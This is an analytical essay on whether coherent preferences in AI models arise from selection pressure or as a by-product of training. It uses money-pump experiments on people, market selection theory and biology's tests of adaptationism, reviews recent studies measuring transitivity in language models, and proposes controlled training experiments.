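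Robson's result applies to AI systems where success compounds. If a company runs a million copies of a trading agent and reinvests the profits, copies that all bet on the same event will win and lose together. The company may do better if each copy bets on a separate event, even on slightly worse terms. Someone who examined one copy would see it turn down the better gamble, even though the choice makes sense for the million copies together. This doesn't happen when a developer tests ten models and keeps the one with the highest average score, because that procedure rewards the arithmetic mean.

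### People who lose money to a pump

Economists have run money pumps on people, using an inconsistency called preference reversal. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, offered students a safer bet with an 81% chance of £4 and a long shot with a 19% chance of £18. Many people choose the safer bet when they can have only one, but put a higher price on the long shot. Someone who does this might price the long shot at £5 and the safer bet at £3. A trader could then sell them the long shot for £5, swap it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and buy that back for £3, leaving them with no bet and £2 less.

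Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people with inconsistent answers through losing trades of this kind. As Loomes and colleagues recount, the participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and kept doing so with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that after losing money, people also became more consistent about hypothetical bets, including bets whose prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, found that explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples was enough to make people more consistent, without taking anyone's money.

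This experiment is the clearest evidence that exploitation can remove incoherence. The experimenters punished inconsistency directly, and the participants became consistent within minutes. But nobody went out of business or failed to reproduce, so they changed through learning rather than selection among people.

It is less clear what they learned. They became consistent mainly by lowering the prices they put on long shots, and Cherry and Shogren found that they also tended to put lower prices on other unlikely prizes, in tasks where no reversal was possible. They may have learned a general lesson about consistency, or they may just as well have learned not to pay much for long shots and become more consistent partly as a by-product of that. If the second explanation is right, the training would do little for inconsistencies unrelated to long shots.

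People rarely learn such lessons in ordinary markets. Loomes and colleagues note that people usually meet an obvious money pump only in a confidence trick, and protect themselves with simple habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers. To test the effect of normal trading, they had 175 students buy and sell the two bets in groups of five or seven. Each auction ran six times, and the median bid or asking price set the market price. Afterwards, the students chose between the bets.

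Those choices and the first-round selling prices showed the usual reversal in 49 students and the opposite one in 10, who chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher. With sixth-round selling prices, 42 students showed the usual reversal and 19 the opposite, so the total rose from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the total also rose, from 49 to 53.

Trading did shrink another inconsistency. People usually ask more to give up a bet than they would pay to get it, but by the sixth round this gap was no longer statistically significant among the traders whose bids set the price. A seller who asks too much misses a profitable sale and can see it straight away. But a student whose prices conflict with a choice between the two bets loses nothing in either auction, because no trade connects them.

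Even a fall in reversals would not have proved that people were correcting their mistakes. James Cox and David Grether had earlier found that reversals became less lopsided when people sold bets in repeated auctions where the second-lowest asking price set the market price. Loomes and colleagues point out that participants in that experiment moved their asking prices toward the market prices they had just seen. The second-lowest asking price is lower than most people's, and people have more room to lower their price for a long shot with a large prize. Someone who merely copied the market price would therefore become more consistent by accident. AI systems that learn from market prices could acquire the same consistency, and lose it if the prices moved the other way.

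Experience in a real market seems to reduce some mistakes but not others. Loomes and colleagues cite John List's finding that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders of sports cards. But List also found that professional card dealers made another mistake, valuing an offer less when something was added to it.

Outside experiments, people who choose more consistently also tend to do better in life. *The roots of rationality* (Bhui, Dorst and colleagues) reports that abilities such as numeracy go with more competent decisions, which in turn go with better financial, social and health outcomes. Numeracy alone could explain much of this, since it helps people compare both gambles and mortgages. The paper also reports mixed evidence on whether coherent people have more accurate beliefs. Even perfectly coherent beliefs can be false, and a useful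 rule can lead to incoherent choices. A correlation between consistency and wealth would show selection for consistency only if consistency made people richer and others then copied how rich people choose.

Developers could imitate Chu and Chu by letting a model trade, charging it each time its trades lead back to where it started, and training it on the results. The human experiments suggest that this might work quickly for the kind of choice the model is trained on. Most training is more like the students' auctions, because it penalizes only mistakes that lead to a bad result on the task.

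### What do markets select?

In the 1950s, the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman defended the assumption of rational behaviour with an argument close to Omohundro's. They argued that irrational traders and firms lose money to rational ones, so the market comes to look rational even if many of the people in it are not. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

Alvaro Sandroni, and later Lawrence Blume and David Easley, proved that traders with correct beliefs end up with nearly all the wealth under certain conditions, which Norman (2020) sets out in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*. The conditions are that all traders are equally patient, at least one has correct beliefs, nobody rules out an event that can happen, and the total amount available to consume stays between fixed limits. Markets are also complete, which means that for every possible event, traders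 can buy or sell something that pays out if it happens.

The mechanism is easiest to see when traders have logarithmic utility. A trader's share *x* of everything consumed then changes from one period to the next according to

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ × *p*/*p̄*

where *p* is the probability that the trader gave to what actually happened, and *p̄* is the average probability that all traders gave to it, weighted by their shares. Suppose it is dry in 60% of seasons. Ann believes this, while Bob thinks it is dry in only 40%. They start with equal shares. After a dry season, Ann's share rises to 0.5 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.6 and Bob's falls to 0.4. Each dry season multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each wet one divides it by 1.5. After a hundred seasons, sixty of them dry, Ann will consume 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 times as much as Bob.

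However, every trader in the model, including Ann and Bob, is coherent. They all maximize expected utility and differ only in their beliefs. The theorem therefore shows that the market selects for accurate beliefs among agents who already satisfy the axioms. It does not directly support the claim that markets remove agents with circular preferences, because the model has no such agents.

Selection for accuracy also fails easily. If Bob values next season's consumption at 95% of this season's and Ann values it at only 85%, Bob will save more. His patience outweighs his mistake, and after the same hundred seasons he will consume about twenty times as much as Ann. The market selects Bob because he saves, and his false belief about the weather is selected along with his saving.

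In incomplete markets, Ann may be unable to profit from being right. She gets rich in the example because Bob bets on rain and she takes the other side. If nobody sells a contract that pays out in dry seasons, they can disagree forever without money changing hands. If rain ruins Bob's crops, his fear of wet seasons might even lead him to save more. Norman cites several studies in which traders with different beliefs survive in incomplete markets.

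The theorem also takes the probability of each event as given, but in Norman's own model traders' beliefs can affect those probabilities. One trader gives the first of two events a 60% chance, and the other gives it 40%. Its actual chance is 60% whenever the first trader is at least as rich as the second, and 40% otherwise. Whoever gets ahead early is therefore more likely to be right from then on. Either trader can end up with nearly all the wealth, and the winner's beliefs will be accurate partly because the winner holds them.

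Real markets have further obstacles. Bhui and colleagues note that exploiting a wrong price takes time and money, and the price may get worse before it gets better, which can ruin a trader who was right. Much also depends on whether people gain by doing the same as others. In one game, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Perfectly rational players who expected the others to be perfectly rational would all guess zero. But when a few players guess high, clever players have to guess higher too, so a few irrational people can move the whole group.

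Markets can produce orderly behaviour without selecting for rational people. Gary Becker showed that even people who shop at random will, on average, buy less of something when its price rises. Suppose each shopper has £12 and spends a random part of it on apples, with an average of £6. The average shopper buys six apples when they are £1 each and three when they are £2 each. The shoppers have no preferences and competition has not removed the irrational ones, but their total purchases follow the law of demand because their budgets limit what they can buy. A fleet of AI purchasing agents with fixed budgets would show the same regularity, however incoherent each agent was.

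The market results apply best to AI systems that trade with their own capital and reinvest what they earn. Among such systems, inaccurate traders should lose money to accurate ones, at least on events they can bet on. An assistant that plans holidays or writes software stakes nothing against its rivals, so false beliefs, and circular preferences that nobody trades on, hurt it only to the extent that its customers notice them.

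## What evidence would separate selected coherence from by-product, and what do AI models show?

A consistent AI model might have become consistent because inconsistent models lost out. It might also have picked up consistency from human text, or from skills it learned for other purposes. Biologists face the same uncertainty about any useful trait, and Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, proposed a way to reduce it. They separate three claims about a trait in a given population:

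- Natural selection played some role in the trait's evolution.
- Natural selection was an important cause of it.
- Natural selection is sufficient to explain the trait, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning that it does better than the available alternatives.

The third claim implies the other two, but they don't imply the third. For a gene variant with a slight advantage, how many of the claims are true depends on population size. In a very small population, a biologist could ignore selection and predict the outcome just as well, so only the first claim is true. In a larger one, the prediction has to include both selection and drift, and in a very large one, selection alone may be enough.

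The third claim can be false even when selection is strong. Sometimes the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene. If two such animals mate, on average only half their offspring will carry both versions, so selection can't spread the best trait to the whole population.

### How the test works

Orzack and Sober test the third claim by comparing a model of selection alone, which they call "censored", with one that also includes drift, genetic constraints or other causes. The claim passes only if the censored model predicts the trait accurately in each individual and the fuller model does not predict it significantly better.

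A good fit to the data doesn't favor a model over a rival that fits equally well. Orzack and Sober cite work by John Gillespie in which a model with selection and a model without it predict the same distribution of results, so biologists need other evidence to choose between them. A better fit can also be misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a model with more causes usually fits the data better because it is more complex, even if it predicts new cases worse.

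Orzack and Sober also want predictions of amounts, because predicting only the direction of an effect is a weak test. In a study of fig wasps, for example, the wasps had more daughters than sons, as the standard model of selection predicts, but the proportions seldom matched the model's figures. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*, the biologists who did this work concluded that researchers must also test a model's assumptions before drawing any conclusion from its success or failure. The forecast that AI systems will become more coherent as they become more capable also predicts only a direction.

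### Objections to the test

In *Testing Adaptationism* (2017), a comment first published in 1996, Brandon and Rausher called both Orzack and Sober's hypothesis and their method seriously flawed. One of their objections concerns where a trait's history begins. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, illustrates it with a population that has three variants of a trait. The fittest variant dies out by chance, and selection then spreads the second fittest. Selection explains everything that happened after the loss, but not why the best variant is missing. Brandon and Rausher suggested starting from the time when all the relevant variants existed.

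Zhang accepts this for a single trait but thinks results from different traits are hard to combine. Orzack and Sober had hoped to settle the wider dispute with 40 or 50 studies, and would have declared adaptationism correct if, say, 45 out of 50 traits proved locally optimal. One of those studies might cover bacteria that evolved a new way of feeding in a laboratory around 2003, and another might cover the eyes of the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, over about 200 million years. Zhang sees no good reason to give the two results equal weight. Biologists also have no agreed list of traits to sample fairly from, and the traits they have studied reflect their own interests. Nobody had carried out the project by 2022.

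The problems of weighting and sampling matter less for AI, because the dispute concerns only one trait, coherence. The starting point still matters. Suppose developers penalize one model for making circular trades, then train a second model to imitate its answers. The second model's coherence is a by-product of imitation if we consider only its own training, but selection helped to produce it if we include the first model's training.

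Zhang's other main objection is that two causes can be impossible to weigh against each other. If a gene has one helpful and one harmful effect, selection spreads the gene, and the harmful effect spreads too because it is genetically linked to the helpful one. Nobody can say how much of the harmful effect's spread is due to selection and how much is due to the link.

The same problem can arise in training. Imagine that developers train four copies of a model differently and offer each one many sets of three options. The first copy, with only basic training, has circular preferences in 12% of the sets. The rate is 5% for the copy with extra training in general skills, 4% for the copy with a penalty for circular trades, and 3% for the copy with both. The penalty therefore lowers the rate by eight percentage points if added first, but by only two if added after the general training. Neither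 number is the penalty's true share of the reduction, but the developers can still tell that removing the penalty and keeping the general training would raise the rate from 3% to 5%.

According to Potochnik's *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, biologists who use optimality models rarely mean that selection was the only important influence on a trait. Often they claim only that their model represents selection's role correctly. A defender of the coherence argument could make a similarly modest claim to describe one pressure among several. That claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't tell us how coherent any system will be.

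### Rival predictions for AI

Orzack and Sober's three claims carry over to AI fairly directly. Selection plays some role if developers have ever discarded a model for wasting money on inconsistent choices. Selection is important if today's models would be noticeably less coherent without it. It is sufficient if we can predict a model's coherence just from knowing which inconsistencies were penalized during its development.

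AI researchers can repeat a model's training with one thing changed, an advantage most field biologists lack. The bluebird study failed because every trial after egg-laying was also a repeat trial. Comparing a small AI model with a large one has a similar weakness, since the two usually differ in data, training and design as well as size. The table gives five comparisons that could separate the explanations. "Cost" here means any penalty, lost reward or lost sale that follows from an inconsistent choice.

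| Comparison | Expected result if selection for coherence produced it | Expected result if coherence is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Choices where inconsistency had a cost, and equally difficult choices where it had none | The model is more consistent where there was a cost | The model is about equally consistent in both |
| Two copies of a model, only one of which is trained with the cost | The copy trained without the cost is less consistent | The copies are about equally consistent |
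| A model before and after developers make it more consistent, with its other abilities unchanged | It does better at whatever developers or customers reward | It does no better |
| Models that differ in ability or training text but faced the same costs | They are about equally consistent | Consistency rises with ability or changes with the text |
| Families of models that different companies trained | They are consistent in the same costly situations, even if their training text differs | They resemble one another only as far as their text and methods do |

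The second comparison is the most direct test of what caused a model's coherence. It works best if the two copies are trained differently from the start. If developers remove the penalty for inconsistency halfway through training, the model may stay consistent because nothing pushes it to change. The third comparison tests whether coherence is useful now. This is relevant to whether selection will preserve it, but doesn't establish how it arose.

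Agreement among ten companies' models may amount to much less than ten separate results, because AI companies train on much of the same public text, and some train on the output of one another's models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in biology. Two species may share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, so biologists can't count them as independent evidence of selection.

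The selection explanation would be much less plausible if models that were never penalized for mistakes during training were as consistent as models that were, and if making a model more consistent never improved its performance. The by-product explanation would be less plausible if two copies of a model with the same training text and general ability differed greatly in consistency because only one had been penalized for its mistakes. Orzack and Sober point out that stories about by-products are as easy to invent as stories about adaptations, so someone who attributes coherence to human text should be able to say which changes to the text would reduce it.

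### Are more capable models more consistent?

The best-known evidence of coherence in AI models comes from Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering*, which found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences. The models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, but the choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for the models.

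Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten companies and made them carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions like those on Quora and had to answer one from each pair. Circular preferences were again rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between the rate of circular preferences (on a logarithmic scale) and a standard index of ability.

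Part of this trend arises because some models tend to choose whichever option appears first, or whichever appears second. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, so a model that always took the first one would in effect choose at random, and many of its preferences would be circular whatever the questions were about. When they left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. A correlation based only on the models' ranks weakened to −0.43, which could be chance. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, such as work in real estate or health care, the correlation among the 13 less biased models was only −0.25.

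Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, because a preference that depends on position is incoherent too. That is reasonable for measuring how incoherent the models are, but explaining why coherence increased requires knowing what caused the circular preferences. Position bias also causes wrong answers on multiple-choice exams, so training for correct answers could reduce it. Some of the gain in coherence would then be a by-product of selection for accuracy.

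Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, dispute the link with capability altogether. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder with seven steps. For example, a ladder might run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. They then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model chooses the fourth step over an unrelated statement half the time, it should choose the fifth step over that statement at least half the time. The seven results for each ladder and unrelated statement form a curve, which passes only if it never falls.

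On average, the models' curves passed 59.5% of the time, although the models picked the better of two steps about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 80.1% of the time when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning, full-size GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time, less than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (74.3%) and slightly less than Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%), a much weaker model. Reasoning helped five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, while GLM-4.5, the exception, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

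This is good evidence that the models are less coherent than pairwise choices suggest, but the ranking of the models is less reliable. Because a curve passes if it never falls, a model that picks the ladder statement every time gets a perfect score without responding to the steps. Opus 4.6 has notably flat curves. In a statistical test, only 58% of them showed a clear upward trend with reasoning on, compared with 86% for the smallest GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which had one of the lowest consistency scores. A flat curve can be sensible, since someone who would always save a life before accepting a generator needn't care how good the generator is. But flat curves mean that the high scores come partly from easy cases.

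*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures incoherence differently, as the share of a model's errors that vary between attempts instead of repeating. That share grew as models reasoned for longer, and in several settings it was higher in larger models. This doesn't contradict the results on preferences, because a model can rank options consistently and still fail at long tasks in unpredictable ways. The share can also grow while the number of unpredictable errors falls. If a small model makes 40 errors, 10 of them unpredictable, and a large one makes 10, 5 of them unpredictable, the share doubles from 25% to 50% even though the large model makes half as many unpredictable errors.

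The strongest models in the studies of preferences were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. By December 2026, the same companies offered GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. We can't tell from these studies how consistent the newer models are, and extending the trend to them is risky because the results are mixed.

### Where are they most consistent?

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* comes closest to the table's first comparison. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, a measure of risk. The models had to answer without reasoning first. When one investment had both a higher return and less risk, every model preferred it. Circular preferences were rare, with models scoring between 0.857 and 1 on a scale where 1 means none.

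The models did much worse on two other tests. When both options were identical, most models strongly favored one position. When Buchanan and Foster added a third, clearly worse option, it often changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. A third option had a similar effect on the jays and honeybees. Scores on the third-option test ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the older and smaller of the two was far more consistent.

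The models were therefore consistent where a mistake would cost money and inconsistent where it would cost little. Choosing between identical investments by position costs nothing, and a change in the strength of a preference alters the choice only when the options are nearly equal, so a mistake there costs little. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would skill at easy comparisons, because an investment with more return and less risk is easy to identify as better. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need equally difficult comparisons that differ in how much a mistake would cost.

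Ajayi and colleagues found large differences between topics. Among models that answered without reasoning, 68% of the curves about life and species passed, but only 38% of those about personal freedom did. With reasoning, the figures were 89% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This fits the idea that models' consistency comes from people and is lowest where people disagree. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

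Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make a more direct case for this explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They suspected that a model trained on the words of millions of people holds several rankings and uses different ones for different answers. Its answers could then form circles, like the combined rankings of the three groups choosing fruit.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether the inconsistencies could be random errors around a single ranking. If they were, a simple rule would hold. Let *p*(A, B) be the probability that the model chooses A over B. Whenever *p*(A, B) and *p*(B, C) are both at least one half,

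*p*(A, C) ≥ max(*p*(A, B), *p*(B, C))

Suppose a model uses the ranking A, B, C for 60% of its answers and the ranking B, C, A for the rest. It chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C every time. The rule then requires it to choose A over C every time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models violated transitivity far more often than random error would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. In the car dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

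A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the analysis found the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings in human answers, 1 in Gemma 4 31B and almost 5 in a version of DeepSeek R1. (The last figure is doubtful, because the method becomes less accurate at about five rankings.)

It is harder to show that these rankings come from different groups of people. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and question type, the analysis found only one ranking, but the answers were still more inconsistent than random error would make them, so something else must be responsible. The analysis also needed several rankings to explain how some models compared city populations, where authors' conflicting values are an unlikely explanation. Changing the mix of authors in the training text would be a better test. If a model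 trained on one community's writing had fewer rankings than one trained on several communities' writing, the case for imitation would be much stronger.

### Does being consistent improve performance?

If selection favors coherence, coherent preferences must at some point affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an effect in seven models. They had each model make many pairwise choices, fitted utilities to some of those choices, and used the utilities to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time, so a single ranking described each model's choices well.

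They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the model in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Half the prompts named an outcome the model had ranked high, and half named one it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake for each piece. Across 8,400 comparisons, the work with the preferred outcome at stake won 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

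When told to make a strong effort, the models produced work that won 76.8% of the time. Models told they were world-class beat models told they were merely skilled 61.2% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse than when the prompt named no outcome. The models were therefore not already doing their best, and the judges could detect differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference.

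These preferences had no detectable effect on the writing, so companies that choose models by how well they write would have no reason to favor one set of preferences over another. The result is less informative about models that choose actions. A purchasing agent's ranking of products, for example, affects what it buys whether or not the ranking makes the agent try harder. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the newest and most expensive models.

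Coherence is more likely to matter in forecasting, because inconsistent probabilities can produce measurable errors. If an AI forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, another trader can profit by betting against both. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that AI forecasters with more consistent answers tend to be more accurate. But knowing more may make forecasters both more consistent and more accurate.

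A short calculation shows how much consistency can contribute on its own. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose that one of the two parties must win. Whichever it is, the forecaster who gives each party 60% has an average score of

(0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26

If the forecaster lowers both numbers to 50%, the average becomes 0.25. Enforcing consistency guarantees an improvement here, but a small one. If one party really has an 80% chance, a forecaster who knows this will average

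0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Better information therefore improves the score nine times as much as consistency alone. A company that selects the most accurate forecaster would still select for consistency, but only weakly, and an inconsistent forecaster with better information could easily win.

### Do separately trained models converge?

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the 20 models largely agreed about which questions they would rather answer. When Wang and colleagues ranked ten types of question by each model's preferences, a typical pair of models had a rank correlation of about 0.79. Nearly all the models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. They agreed less about professional tasks, with typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 and several pairs near zero.

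This is agreement about what to prefer, which coherence arguments don't predict. The shared preferences are more useful as evidence about by-products, because some of them seem commercially undesirable. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Many customers want AI to do tedious work, so selection by customers would probably favor the opposite preference.

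Wang and colleagues conclude that standard training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. If they are right, a stable preference can appear in models from ten companies without anyone selecting for it. An obvious possible explanation is that the models imitate human writers, who also find sorting words dull, but Wang and colleagues did not give people the same choices for comparison.

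The investment choices show a similar mix of agreement and difference. All twelve models avoided risk, but the strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's preferences with the formula

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²)

where *μ* is the expected return in percent, *σ* is its standard deviation and *β* measures aversion to risk. Suppose one investment returns 12% with a standard deviation of 25%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%. Qwen 3 8B has a *β* of about 0.003, which gives the first investment a value of 9.7 and the second a value of 7.5, so it should take the riskier one. Ministral 3 8B has a *β* of about 0.011. The values become 3.5 and 6.2, and it should take the safer one.

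Different model families have therefore become similarly consistent in these simple choices without acquiring the same preferences. We would expect this if selection for avoiding losses produced the consistency, because many different attitudes to risk are safe from money pumps. We would also expect it if every model had learned to compare numbers and had picked up its attitude to risk from its particular training data.

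### Comparing training with and without the cost

Researchers often study what later training adds by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version that the developer has trained further to follow instructions. Ajayi and colleagues included one such comparison, in which the base version of GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the ladder tests and the finished version passed 79.5% without reasoning.

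The two scores may not be comparable, so the gap may be weaker evidence than it looks that later training creates coherence. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, but scored the finished models by the answers they gave. The finished models usually chose the same option almost every time, so many of their curves were flat and passed. Exact ties between probabilities are much rarer, and a tiny dip would be enough to fail a curve. The base model also showed a clear upward trend in 87.4% of its curves, the second-highest figure of the sixteen configurations, so it may have been sensitive to the steps but slightly uneven.

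*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) identifies a more general problem with comparing base models to their later-trained versions. Base models of up to 12 billion parameters could not do the study's judging task at all. Later training gave them the ability to judge and may also have added knowledge about what to prefer, and the comparison can't separate these effects. Similarly, a base model that gives inconsistent answers to questions about gambles may just be failing to treat them as questions to answer.

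Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a model that already follows instructions. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model of this kind to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched their targets. This shows that developers can deliberately train a consistent preference into a model, but it doesn't show that ordinary training or competition would produce the same preference.

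None of these studies trained one copy of a model to avoid money pumps and compared it with an otherwise identical copy. In a fairly simple version of this experiment, both copies would practise the same trades for equally long, but only one would lose reward when its trades went in a circle. Researchers would then test both on goods that neither had traded, because the people in Chu and Chu's experiment may have learned only to put lower prices on long shots. Testing both copies on unrelated work, such as programming, would also show whether the more consistent copy was more useful.

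It would not take many questions to find a difference in consistency. If one copy has circular preferences in 5% of sets of three options and the other in 3%, the difference equals two standard errors when

*n* = (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97)/0.01² ≈ 770

independent sets for each copy. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of tasks a developer might need to find out whether the same difference affects performance. The researchers would have to repeat the training several times, because a single copy might be more consistent by luck.
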